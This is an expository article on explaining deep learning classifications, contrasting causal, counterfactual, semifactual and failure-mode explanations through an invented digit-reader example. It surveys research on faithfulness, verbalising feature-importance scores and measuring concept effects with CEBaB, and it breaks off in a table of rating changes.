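# Causal, counterfactual and failure-mode explanations of deep learning classifications

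## Classifiers, decision boundaries and the questions an explanation answers

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed set. An image of a handwritten digit might be labelled "4" or "9", and a loan application "approve" or "refuse". A deep learning classifier uses a neural network, which is a long chain of simple calculations with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights automatically from examples that people have usually labelled. Nobody writes down the rule that the trained network follows. The user gets a label, perhaps with a confidence figure, but no explanation of why it was chosen.

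An explanation in words tries to fill that gap. A causal explanation names the feature of the input that produced the label. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the label, and a semifactual explanation describes one that would not have. A boundary-condition explanation gives the conditions within which a classification, or its reliability, holds. A failure-mode explanation describes a kind of input on which the classifier is wrong unusually often, and may or may not include the reason. These explanations answer different questions, and different facts make them true. People tend not to distinguish them in conversation ("it was because the top was closed"), which is often harmless but can lead someone to mistake a good answer to one question for an answer to another.

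Most classifiers compute a score for each label and output the label with the highest score. When there are only two labels, a single score and a threshold are enough. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the output switches from one label to another. If inputs had only two measurements, the boundary would be a line that one could draw on paper. Even a small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784, so people can't view the whole boundary of a real image classifier and have to investigate it piece by piece. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, give a typical question: "How far would I need to move this attribute to change your decision?" They also use the boundary to sort explanations. A heat map of the important pixels shows which attributes the classifier used, but in their scheme an explanation must include some information about the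 decision boundary to show how the classifier used them.

### A worked example

The example that follows is invented, and far simpler than any real system. Suppose a digit reader has only two possible outputs, "4" and "9", and works from two measurements, each running from 0 to 1. Top closure, *c*, measures how nearly the strokes at the top of the digit meet: 0 for an open fork, 1 for a sealed loop. Slant, *s*, measures how far the digit leans. The reader computes a score

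*z* = 4*c* + 0.5*s* − 2.2

and outputs "9" when *z* is above 0 and "4" otherwise. Its decision boundary is the line where *z* equals 0. For a fully upright digit that line falls at a closure of 0.55, and for a digit with the greatest possible slant it falls at 0.425.

Now someone writes a 4 with a closed top, so that *c* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.4. The score is 3.6 + 0.2 − 2.2 = 1.6, and the reader outputs "9".

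The causal explanation is "labelled 9 because the top is closed". Closure contributed 3.6 to the score and slant only 0.2. Without the closure term, *z* would drop to −2.0 and the label would be "4". Removing the slant term would only lower *z* to 1.4, which still gives "9".

The counterfactual is "had top closure been below 0.5, the label would have been 4". The 0.5 comes from holding the slant at 0.4 and solving for the closure at which *z* reaches 0.

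The semifactual is "even if the slant had been anything from 0 to 1, the label would still have been 9". With closure at 0.9, *z* stays between 1.4 and 1.9 across that range.

All of these statements are true, but none of them shows that the reader got the digit wrong. They would be just as true if the writer had meant a 9. To find errors, someone has to collect digits and record what their writers meant. Suppose they collect 100 real 4s, of which 8 have a closure above 0.55 and the other 92 have a closure below 0.42. Since *z* is positive at every slant when closure is above 0.55 and negative at every slant when it is below 0.42, the reader misreads all 8 and no others. The failure mode is therefore "the reader misreads 4s with closed tops".

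The causal sentence, the counterfactual and the semifactual concern only the classifier, so anyone who has the formula can check them by hand. Checking the failure mode also requires the true labels, which the formula doesn't contain. The rate of 8 in 100 depends on the handwriting as well as the classifier. In a town where schools teach children to close their 4s, the error rate would be much higher with the same weights.

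There is a further catch for the user. The failure mode speaks of *4s* with closed tops, and a user looking at an output of "9" does not yet know whether the digit is a 4. To decide how far to distrust that "9", the user would also have to know how common closed-top 9s are, which a collection of 4s cannot reveal. (People can learn such error patterns all the same; experimenters have used rule cards to train them on a digit classifier's mistakes.)

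The slant sentence also needs care, because it is true of this digit but not of the reader in general. For a digit with a closure of exactly 0.5, *z* is 0.5*s* − 0.2, so the slant alone determines the label. This is the difference between local and global explanation. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) defines a global explanation as one that describes how the overall model works, and a local explanation as one that concerns a specific input and its output. The causal, counterfactual and semifactual sentences above are all local. The failure mode doesn't fit either category very well, since it covers a kind of input rather than a single digit or the whole reader.

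### Two senses of "boundary condition"

The misread 4 also shows why the phrase "boundary condition" can be confusing. In the stability sense, it means the limits within which an output stays the same. At a slant of 0.4, the output stays "9" as long as closure is above 0.5, so a digit with a closure of 0.9 is well within those limits. In the reliability sense, it means the limits within which people can rely on the output. The same digit is outside those limits because its classification, though very stable, is wrong.

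The literature uses "boundary conditions" in both senses. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, use the term in the reliability sense, for a system's "competence envelope", the regions where it does and does not perform well. Lim, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Why these Explanations?*, use it in the stability sense when they describe rules as statements of the boundary conditions between dissimilar groups, meaning the decision boundary.

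Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, combines these senses in one sentence, which says that new users of an AI system should learn its boundary conditions and failure modes by practising on curated sets of failures and on counterfactual examples. The failures teach users where the system is unreliable, while the counterfactual examples, in which a small change to the input flips the prediction, teach them where the output is unstable. Both are worth knowing, but practice on flipped predictions will not by itself show users where the errors are. Elsewhere Lee uses the unambiguous terms "reliability boundaries" and "regions-of-no-use", the latter for contexts in which people should not trust the recommendations.

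The cleanest separation is in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, who write *h*(*x*) for the model's output on an input *x* and define the model's error boundary as a function

*f* : (*x*, *h*(*x*)) → {T, F}

which returns T when the output is correct for that input and F when it is not. They warn readers not to confuse it with the decision boundary. The definition makes the dependence on true labels explicit, because without them nobody could fill in a single T or F.

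Bansal and colleagues also name two properties that determine how easy an error boundary is to describe. A parsimonious boundary can be stated with one or two conditions on one or two features. A boundary is non-stochastic if the stated conditions separate every mistake from every correct output. Their example is a classifier that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital. If it errs on every young patient with low blood pressure and on no one else, the boundary is non-stochastic. If it gets 10 per cent of those patients right, the boundary is more stochastic, and a doctor who knows the rule will sometimes override a correct recommendation.

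The digit reader's error boundary is perfectly clean on the 100 invented 4s. Real error boundaries are seldom this clean, and Bansal and colleagues give several reasons. A model may use a simpler rule that gets some cases near its decision boundary wrong. The outcome may be partly random. The user also may not see the features the model uses, so inputs that differ for the model look identical to the person trying to predict its mistakes.

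### Which question is the user asking?

People who ask for an explanation of a label usually have a specific question in mind, which they often don't state fully. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications and concluded that why-questions are contrastive. Someone who asks why event P happened wants to know why P happened instead of some other event Q, which Miller calls the foil. People also expect to hear one or two causes selected from a possibly endless number, rather than the complete cause.

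The foil affects what counts as an answer. Suppose the invented reader could output all ten digits. The closed top could explain why it gave "9" rather than "4", but not why it gave "9" rather than "8", because an 8 also has a closed top. The answer to the second question would have to be the missing lower loop, even though the input and output are the same in both cases.

Several researchers have tried to list the questions an explanation can answer. Lim and Dey drew up an early list for context-aware applications, which respond to sensor readings, such as a phone that infers whether its owner is sitting or walking. Lim and colleagues later restated it for machine learning in general. On their list, a user may ask what the inputs were, what the output is and what else it could have been, how certain the system is, why it gave this output, why it did not give another, what it would do with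 different inputs, and how to get a different output. They added the question of when a given output occurs, which can be answered with circumstances or example cases.

Mohseni and colleagues have six types:

- *how* the model works overall
- *why* it gave this prediction for this input
- *why not* the output the user expected
- *what if* the input or the model's settings were different
- *how to* change the input or model so as to get another output, which they equate with counterfactual explanation
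- *what else* the model treats in the same way, answered with similar examples

Much of this corresponds to the types of verbal explanation. A causal explanation answers "why", while a counterfactual answers "how to" and often "why not" as well. Lim and colleagues regard "how to" and "why not" as essentially the same question if the answer is expressed as a rule. Feature weights are a much less useful answer. The rule "below 0.5" shows how far closure would have to fall, but "closure contributed 3.6 to the score" does not.

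Semifactuals, and boundary-condition explanations in the stability sense, are covered less well. The nearest question is "what if", but each what-if tests only one change. Someone could try a slant of 0.7 on the misread 4, see the classifier output "9" again, and still not know what it would output at 0.8. A semifactual covers the whole range, so it is more useful but also harder to establish for a classifier whose formula nobody can solve.

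Neither list includes "When is it wrong?" The closest question is about certainty, but a wrong answer can look fairly confident. The invented reader misread a 4 as a "9" with a score of 1.6, when the highest score it can ever produce is 2.3. The omission is odd, because people do seem to ask about failures. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) presents a dataset of questions that people would put to a household robot. Questions about the robot's capabilities form the second-largest category, and another 77 are what-if questions about potential problems. This evidence is only suggestive, because household robots are not classifiers. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving end-users "behavior descriptions", which are details of how an AI performs on subgroups of cases. A behavior description that reports poor performance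 is a failure-mode explanation. Which of all these questions deserves an answer depends on what the person asking wants to do, such as appeal a decision or repair the classifier.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the person who wrote the closed-top 4 is told instead that it was labelled 9 because the stem leans, as it does in many people's 9s. This explanation is wrong, because no change in slant would have changed the label, but it is reasonable to believe. It is plausible without being faithful. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces a person, while faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what determines the classifier's output.

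Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) are the usual source for this distinction. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) summarises them as arguing that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement. Faithfulness also comes in degrees, a view that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts from them. The explanation "Because the top is closed and the digit leans" would be partly faithful, since it names the feature that decided the classification but adds one that barely affected it.

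Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds utility, meaning whether the explanation helps a user achieve a goal, such as making more accurate decisions. Sun treats the three as complementary and warns that a readable, persuasive explanation may still misrepresent the model, give users unjustified confidence in it and obscure its failure modes. Anyone who believed the slant story, for example, would look for errors among slanted digits and miss the closed-top 4s.

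It takes seconds to show that the slant story is false when the classifier is a two-term formula, but exposing a false explanation of a deep network may be very hard. Sheh and Monteath separate introspective explanations, which draw on the process that produced the decision, from post-hoc rationalisations, which come from observing the classifier from outside. A post-hoc rationalisation may match the classifier on every input tried so far but differ on others, and in general the only way to find those inputs is to keep testing. They add that an end-user may be unable to tell which kind of explanation they have.

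Faithfulness is the right test for a causal explanation, but it is less useful for a failure-mode explanation that gives no reason for the errors. "The reader misreads 4s with closed tops" doesn't describe what happened inside the reader, so we only need to check whether the errors occur on those 4s.

### The Explanation Scorecard

*Evaluating Machine-Generated Explanations* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) ranks the types of explanation that the question lists above put side by side. Its Explanation Scorecard grew out of discussions with developers in an explainable-AI programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The scorecard has seven levels above a null level at which the user can only guess. The right-hand column applies each level to the invented digit reader.

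| Level | What the user gets | For the digit reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | What the system looked at | The top of the digit, highlighted |
| 2. Instances of success | Cases it got right | Some closed-top 9s with the output "9" |
| 3. Instances of failure | Cases it got wrong | The eight closed-top 4s with the output "9" |
| 4. AI reasoning | How it decides | "9" whenever 4*c* + 0.5*s* exceeds 2.2 |
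| 5. Diagnosis of failures | Why it got those cases wrong | In these 4s, closure alone carries the score past the threshold |
| 6. Exploration | What happens to the output when the input changes, through counterfactuals and semifactuals | Closure below 0.5 gives "4"; no change of slant does |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | A way to correct the system or its explanations, which adapt in turn | The user marks the eight 4s, and both the reader and its explanations adjust |

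The levels rank explanations by how much they support the user's sense-making, which is the person's own effort to work out how the system behaves and when to rely on it. Hoffman and colleagues write that the levels do not simply run from "weaker to better". They define no step for checking the explanation against the classifier, so a false counterfactual would sit at level 6, above an accurate heat map at level 1.

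Their own scorings show how much support and accuracy can differ. One entry is a set of pictures from an experiment on image classifiers, in which several methods mark the regions of a photograph that supposedly mattered. They gave it level 2 because the examples were all correct classifications. One of the pictures came from an edge detector, which traces outlines in the photograph without using the classifier.

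The scorings also place causal explanations at different levels. One system's explanation was that an organ in a scan was the bladder because it was stretched and lay below the right kidney. This was scored at level 1, as a list of features. A self-driving car's explanation was that it was slowing because it was approaching an intersection and the light was red. This was scored at level 4, as a decision rule. Both have the form "A because of B". The car's explanation component already contained sentences pairing actions with reasons for the events in its training data, so a level 4 score doesn't guarantee that the red light slowed the car. Failure-mode explanations are easier to separate, since examples of errors belong at level 3 and errors with their reasons belong at level 5.

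To test the scale, Hoffman and colleagues started from 165 reports published between 2019 and 2021 and scored the 34 systems that had real machine-generated explanations to examine. Two raters agreed only about half the time at first, and reached full agreement after three rounds and several changes to the definitions. No system was scored at level 5. One system, for autonomous vehicles, diagnosed failures but also let users explore changes to the input, and it was scored at level 6 because a system takes the score of its highest feature. Hoffman and colleagues suspected that more systems would reach level 5 by the time they published. Level 5 is demanding because a developer needs true labels to find the errors and then a faithful causal explanation of why they happen.

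## How causal explanations are put into words

Unlike the invented digit reader, a deep network has no short formula that gives an explanation such as "labelled 9 because the top is closed". Explaining its labels in words requires a way to choose a feature and a way to write a sentence about it. The methods differ mainly in what information they use to write the sentence. If that information leaves out what affected the classifier's scores, the sentence can be fluent and true of the input but wrong about why the classifier chose the label.

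### Justifying a label and reporting what produced it

In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) distinguish two uses of "because". An introspection explanation describes how the model arrived at its output, as in "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation". A justification explanation describes how the visible evidence fits the output, as in saying the bird is a Western Grebe "because it has red eyes". They built justifications, arguing that people without detailed knowledge of computer vision would find them more useful.

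A justification explains why the bird in the photograph is a grebe, and a bird watcher who had never heard of the classifier could give one by looking at the photograph. A report explains why the classifier output "grebe", which nobody can tell from the photograph alone. A justification and a report can use exactly the same words. People can also justify wrong labels. The closed-top 4 isn't a 9, but someone could justify calling it one by pointing out that it has a closed top, as 9s do.

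### Naming what sets the class apart

Hendricks and colleagues built a system that writes about photographs of birds. A classifier with 84% accuracy predicts the species. A text generator then receives 8,192 numbers from the classifier's second-to-last layer, which summarise the photograph, and a vector that represents the predicted species. It writes one word at a time, basing each on both inputs and the words before it.

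Two terms guide the generator's training. The relevance loss is high when the generator gives a low probability to the words that a person wrote about the same photograph, so it keeps the text close to what is visible. By itself it would allow "this is a white bird with grey wings", which fits many species. The discriminative loss therefore rewards sentences that identify the species. Training minimises

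*L*<sub>R</sub> − λ E[*p*(*C* | *w*)]

where *L*<sub>R</sub> is the relevance loss, *w* is a sentence sampled from the generator, *C* is the correct species, and λ sets the balance between the terms. The probability *p*(*C* | *w*) comes from a second classifier that reads only the sentence. It was a fairly weak judge, naming the right species for just 22% of human-written sentences, though with 200 species to choose from that is far above chance.

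The photographs came from the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, which has 11,788 images of 200 North American species. Other researchers had collected five sentences for each image from people who were describing the birds, not explaining classifications.

Hendricks and colleagues compared their full system with a description model, which received only the photograph, and a definition model, which received only the species. On CIDEr, which measures overlap with human sentences and gives extra weight to unusual phrases, the full system scored 56.7, the definition model 43.8 and the description model 42.0. Two experienced bird watchers then ranked sentences from five models for 91 photographs by how well they explained the classification. The full system had the best average rank, 2.78, but the definition model was close behind at 2.92, even though it writes the same sentence for every bird of a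 species. A sentence can evidently seem like a good explanation to an expert without depending on the photograph or on how the classifier processed it.

Neither loss depends on which features changed the classifier's output. If the classifier recognised a species by the branches it perches on, the generator could still write about the red eye that people mention. It can also name features that aren't in the image. When Hendricks and colleagues gave it a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", a very colourful species, it described colours that the bird didn't have. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), a follow-up, added a model that checks whether each phrase matches something in the image. This can catch absent features, but not features that are in the image but that the classifier didn't use.

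### Learning from explanations that people wrote

A generator can also learn from explanations written by people. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected them for a language task in which a classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The classifier outputs "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. In one example, an adult is holding a stick in the premise and walking away empty-handed in the hypothesis. The label is "contradiction", and the explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

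More than 6,000 crowd workers wrote explanations for about 570,000 pairs. Each worker saw a pair with its correct label, highlighted the words that seemed essential to the label, and wrote a sentence that reused at least half of them. Camburu and colleagues had workers redo the 11% of explanations that followed empty templates, such as repeating the whole premise and adding that it implies the hypothesis. In a sample of 1,000 explanations, the error rate was 9.6% overall and nearly 20% for entailment.

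These explanations are also justifications, because the workers explained why the label was right without seeing a classifier. Camburu and colleagues then built the explanations into classifiers in two ways.

In Camburu and colleagues' predict-and-explain design, a network encodes a pair of sentences and a classifier picks the label. A text generator receives the same encoding, with the predicted label as its first word, and writes the explanation. Accuracy was 83.96%, practically the same as the 84.01% of a network that gave no explanations. The researchers read the first 100 test explanations and, among the 80 cases with a correct label, scored 34.68% of the explanations as correct.

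In the explain-then-predict design, one network writes the explanation without receiving a label, and another picks the label from the explanation alone. Accuracy fell to about 81.7%, but the share of correct explanations rose to 49.8%, or 64.27% with an attention mechanism that let the generator focus on individual words. Some of the difference probably comes from tuning rather than from the order of the two steps, because the researchers tuned the predict-and-explain network for label accuracy and the explain-then-predict networks for the quality of the text.

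"Correct" here means correct about the two sentences, not about the network. Earlier work had shown that a network could get 67% of these labels right from the hypothesis alone, partly because words like "nobody" and "sleeping" occur mostly in contradictions. If a predict-and-explain classifier outputs "contradiction" because of the word "sleeping", the generator will probably still write something sensible about the premise, because the workers did. None of them would have explained a label by saying that "sleeping" is common in contradictions, so the generator has no examples of the true explanation to learn from.

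Generating the explanation first and then predicting the label from it rules out one kind of error, because the label does depend on the text. But the network that writes the text may already have selected a label for a bad reason, in which case the explanation only encodes that label. This is easy to do because, as Camburu and colleagues point out, people usually phrase an explanation so that the label is obvious. They note that this isn't true of every explanation, since "A woman is a person" could support either entailment or contradiction, depending on the hypothesis. A network that received only the human explanations recovered the label 96.83% of the time.

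Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) make a similar complaint in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*. They say that generators trained on human explanations for images often reproduce the annotators' biases instead of the model's reasoning. One newer response is to change the training data. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains explainers on the output of procedures that examine a model's internals, so the examples are at least about the model.

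### What readers take highlighted evidence to mean

The trouble with explaining first also affects explanations that look faithful by design. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) examined text classifiers in which a selector highlights some of the words and a predictor picks the label from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the highlights as faithful because the predictor received nothing else.

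Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this isn't enough. Drawing on Miller's survey of the social sciences, they divide the explanation of behaviour into causal attribution, which identifies the chain of events behind a decision, and social attribution, which assigns an intent to that chain. People make both kinds of attribution, even about machines. A reader who sees highlighted words will assume that the model either summarised the text and then decided, or decided and then marked its evidence. Either way, the reader takes the meaning of those words to be the model's reason, but the two-part design doesn't guarantee that it is.

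They illustrate the gap with an invented review whose writer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The classifier outputs "negative" because "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews in its training data. But the selector learned to highlight from people, who avoid giving a country as their reason, so it passes on only "disappointed", from which the predictor outputs "negative". The predictor did receive only "disappointed", but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have made the label positive, so a reader who accepts the highlight as the reason is misled.

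The pattern of highlights can also encode the label, for instance if they fall near the start of the text for one class and near the end for another. Jacovi and Goldberg call these Trojan explanations. To test whether real systems allowed them, they trained a network to predict a system's decisions from the positions of its highlights alone. On film reviews, where guessing would get 50%, the network reached 69% for one system and 54% for another. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that the systems' predictors used the pattern, only that they could have.

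More convincing highlights wouldn't help, since a word like "disappointed" is already a very plausible reason. Jacovi and Goldberg consider pursuing plausibility an ethical problem, because users want to understand a decision, and a system built to persuade them will also persuade them when it is wrong. They ask instead for aligned faithfulness, which requires that the explanation describe the causal chain accurately and that the system behave as readers will assume from the explanation. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that only an interpretation can have this property, since evidence means nothing until someone interprets it.

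Their own design, predict-select-verify, reverses the order. The predictor picks a label from the full text, so the selector can no longer influence it. The selector then highlights some words, and a check confirms that the predictor gives the same label when it receives only those words. The check guarantees that the words are sufficient for the label, but Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that they are all the evidence. In the film review, "disappointed" could pass the check even if "Iran" had produced the original label. A highlight that passes is better than a bare justification because the classifier's behaviour supports it, but it still isn't a report of what produced the label.

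### Turning importance scores into sentences

Some methods start from measurements of the classifier rather than from human sentences. A feature-importance method scores each part of the input by how far that part pushed the output towards or away from a label. SHAP, the most widely used method for tabular data, averages a feature's contribution over all combinations of features. A template can then turn the top-scoring features into a sentence ("The reader mainly relied on top closure"), or a language model can word the explanation more freely.

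A verbal explanation can be wrong because the scores misrepresent the classifier or because the sentence misrepresents the scores. In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022) use the term explainer-faithfulness for how accurately the sentence represents the scores. Sentences built from a template are automatically faithful in this sense, but they also repeat any errors in the scores.

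Feldhus and colleagues scored the words behind a neural network's classifications of film reviews and news articles, then compared explanations of those scores written with templates and by GPT-3.5. Their ten participants preferred GPT-3.5's explanations, rating those for film reviews 5.80 out of 7 for helpfulness, against 4.46 for the templates. But one of GPT-3.5's film review explanations misquoted "good premise" as "bad premise", and another listed two of the lowest-scoring words as important. GPT-3.5 interpreted negative scores correctly in only 72.5% of the film reviews, apparently because a negative score is easy to confuse with a negative opinion. In 90% of the news articles, it added associations that the scores don't contain, such as a link between certain words and business.

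By January 2025, when the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) appeared, many systems used language models to put explanations into words. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, has its language model describe the scores but never asks it for its own reasons for a classification. This limit is sensible, but the text can still misstate the scores. *How good is my story?* (2024) reversed the signs in tables of SHAP values, so that features that had pushed towards a label appeared to push away from it. Depending on the language model, the text still gave the original sign in up to 30% of cases, compared with the 4% or so that the researchers expected. In those cases the text followed common sense about the subject instead of the table.

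Some prompts invite explanations that go beyond the scores. The prompt in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) asks for a suggestion as to why a feature contributed in a certain direction. But a score of 3.6 for closure shows only that closure pushed the output towards "9". If the explanation added that this is because 9s have closed loops, the reader couldn't tell where the report of the score ended and the added justification began.

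Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured how often this translation goes wrong. Five language models wrote explanations of unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education, using 100 cases from each of four datasets. The classifiers were random forests, which combine many decision trees, rather than deep networks, but turning SHAP scores into text is the same task. The table gives the percentage of feature values, directions of influence and importance ranks that were correct in each model's explanations.

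| Language model | Values | Directions | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |

Most of the errors in direction presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these plausible falsehoods. In one dataset, having one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, reasoning that longer experience goes with stability.

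They also recorded a clear case of an explanation naming an unused feature. The education classifier never received data on students' health, and the prompt included this fact. GPT-4o mini still told some students in poor health that their health could significantly affect their ability to focus and do well. Two of the other models also included health in their explanations.

The stronger models made far fewer of these errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 misrepresented 3% of favourable features as unfavourable, while the two small models did so for more than half. Another option is to check the text after it is written. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one language-model agent writes the story, and others look for errors and send feedback for a revision. Errors in wording are therefore becoming manageable, and errors in the scores themselves may soon matter more.

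There is also reason to doubt that fluent wording helps much. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) studied question answering, not classification. They asked GPT-5-mini to predict how another model would answer a new question about a passage, with and without an explanation of that model's previous answer. A template that quoted the most influential sentence raised the rate of exact matches by 10 to 17 percentage points across three models. When GPT-4o mini rewrote the top-ranked evidence as one fluent sentence, the gain was only about 2 points. Hong and Roth conclude that the information in an explanation matters more than its fluency.

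### From the classifier's internals to a phrase

Unlike words and table columns, pixels don't have names, so an importance score can mark a patch of a photograph without showing whether the classifier responded to its colour, its texture or the object in it. Recent methods for images therefore look for nameable features inside the network.

*Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek, 2024) describes a pipeline that explains a classifier's predictions in words. It first finds the ten neurons that most influenced a prediction. For each neuron, another program finds training images that activate it strongly and writes a phrase for what they have in common, such as "gushes of water". The pipeline also records where in the photograph the neuron was active. GPT-4 then turns the phrases and locations into a paragraph. One such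 paragraph explains the label "lakeside" by water in the lower half of the picture, mountains in the upper half and "items with straight features", which is less helpful. Human checkers found invented content in 8% of the texts, and the pipeline did better than older generators in intervention tests. However, if the phrase for a neuron is wrong, the explanation will be wrong even if GPT-4 copies the phrase perfectly.

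TEXTER, a 2025 system from Yamauchi and colleagues, finds the six internal units that contributed most to a prediction and generates an artificial image that activates them strongly, rather than captioning each neuron separately. It then looks for the phrases closest to that image in CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in a shared space. For a photograph labelled "cat", it returned "whisker spots". Its predecessor, Text-To-Concept, compared the classifier's representation of the whole photograph with a list of phrases, and explained the same label with "cushions", which were prominent in the picture.

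Similarity still isn't influence, however. The phrase closest to the artificial image may describe something that hardly affects the label. The same three researchers addressed this with FaithTrace, which Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, describe. For each candidate phrase *t*, FaithTrace works out the direction *v*<sub>t</sub> in which the classifier's internal representation *z* would have to move to match the phrase better. It then computes

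influence(*t*) = ∇*g*<sub>c</sub>(*z*) · *v*<sub>t</sub>

where *g*<sub>c</sub> is the classifier's score for the predicted class and *v*<sub>t</sub> has length 1. The result is the rate at which the class score rises as the representation moves towards the phrase. FaithTrace outputs the phrases with the highest values, from a list of 130 that other AI models suggest for each prediction.

For the image classifier ResNet-50, the top phrase from Text-To-Concept had a negative influence in 39% of cases, meaning that moving towards it lowered the score for the predicted class. The figure was 25% for TEXTER and under 4% for FaithTrace. This comparison favours FaithTrace, which picks phrases by the same quantity the test measures. FaithTrace explained a "goldfish" label with "glass aquarium". When a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron, the older methods returned "bird in motion" and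 "foraging behavior", while FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat". Most of the heron photographs in the training data show wetlands, so the phrase may well point to a real flaw in the classifier. A generator trained to write about beaks and plumage would probably have missed it.

But even a high influence score doesn't show that the named feature produced the label, because the score is a slope, which can be steep whether or not the feature is present. In the digit reader, *z* rises by 4 for each unit of closure, whether the digit has an open top or a sealed loop. Likewise, the FaithTrace score shows that *more* wetland would make "heron" more likely. To find out whether the background of that photograph caused the mistake, someone would have to change the background and run the classifier again.

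## Whether the stated reason caused the classification

To test whether a stated reason caused a classification, a tester can change the concept cited in the explanation, keep the rest of the input fixed, and measure how much the output changes. Changing the background of the heron photograph and running the classifier again would be one example. A concept here is any property of an input that people have words for, such as a wetland background, a slanted stem or rude service. If the output hardly changes, the concept probably did not cause the classification, though it may still correlate with the label in the data.

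### Measuring the effect of a concept

Write *f*(*x*) for the classifier's output on an input *x*, and *x*′ for the same input after someone has changed one concept and nothing else. The effect of the change on that input is

effect(*x*) = *f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)

and the average effect over *N* inputs is

average effect = (1/*N*) Σ [*f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>′) − *f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)]

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) calls the effect on one input the "individual causal concept effect" and takes its definition of the average effect from earlier work by Goyal, Shalit and Kim. The output can be a score, a probability, or a label coded as 0 or 1. An explanation of a single label depends on the effect for that input, while a general statement such as "the classifier marks restaurants down for bad service" needs the average. The average can be zero even when a change affects every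 input, if it raises half the scores and lowers the other half by the same amount.

Most datasets don't contain *x*′. If a diner disliked the food, the dataset has the review they wrote but not the one they would have written after a good meal. An observational estimate doesn't need *x*′. It is the classifier's average output on inputs that have the concept minus its average on inputs that lack it, and it is inaccurate when the concept tends to occur together with another one that the classifier relies on.

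The invented digit reader, which computes a score of 4*c* + 0.5*s* − 2.2 from closure *c* and slant *s*, shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose someone collects 100 digits in a place where people who slant their writing also tend to close their loops. Closure is 0.9 for closed tops and 0.2 for open ones, and slant is either 1 or 0.

| Digits | Number | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted, closed top | 40 | 1.9 | 9 |
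| Slanted, open top | 10 | −0.9 | 4 |
| Upright, closed top | 10 | 1.4 | 9 |
| Upright, open top | 40 | −1.4 | 4 |

Straightening a slanted digit without changing its top lowers its score by exactly 0.5, and doing this to all 50 slanted digits changes no labels. The slanted digits score 2.18 higher on average than the upright ones (1.34 versus −0.84), but the other 1.68 comes from closure, which averages 0.76 among the slanted digits and 0.34 among the upright ones. The reader outputs "9" for 80% of the slanted digits and 20% of the upright ones, so anyone who saw only the average scores and these percentages would conclude that slant is a major cause of the label.

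If the analyst has recorded closure, an easy remedy is to compare slanted digits that have closed tops with upright digits that also have closed tops. The difference is 1.9 − 1.4 = 0.5, which is the right answer. This method, called matching, can't correct for a confounding concept that nobody recorded.

### Restaurant reviews that people rewrote

CEBaB uses people to write the missing reviews. Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and asked crowd workers to make one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambience or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned, and leave everything else alone. In a toy example, a review praises the lobster and decor but complains of a rude waiter, and the edit makes the lobster terrible and changes nothing else. Five workers then judged each text on the four aspects, and five gave it an overall rating of one to five stars. The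 benchmark has 15,089 texts. In 99% of the edits, most of the judges agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

With both versions of a review, anyone can run a classifier on each and subtract one predicted rating from the other. The table shows the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive, for the human ratings and for the predictions of BERT, a language model that Abraham and colleagues trained to predict those ratings.

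| Aspect | Change in BERT's rating | Change in human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Ambience | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 |

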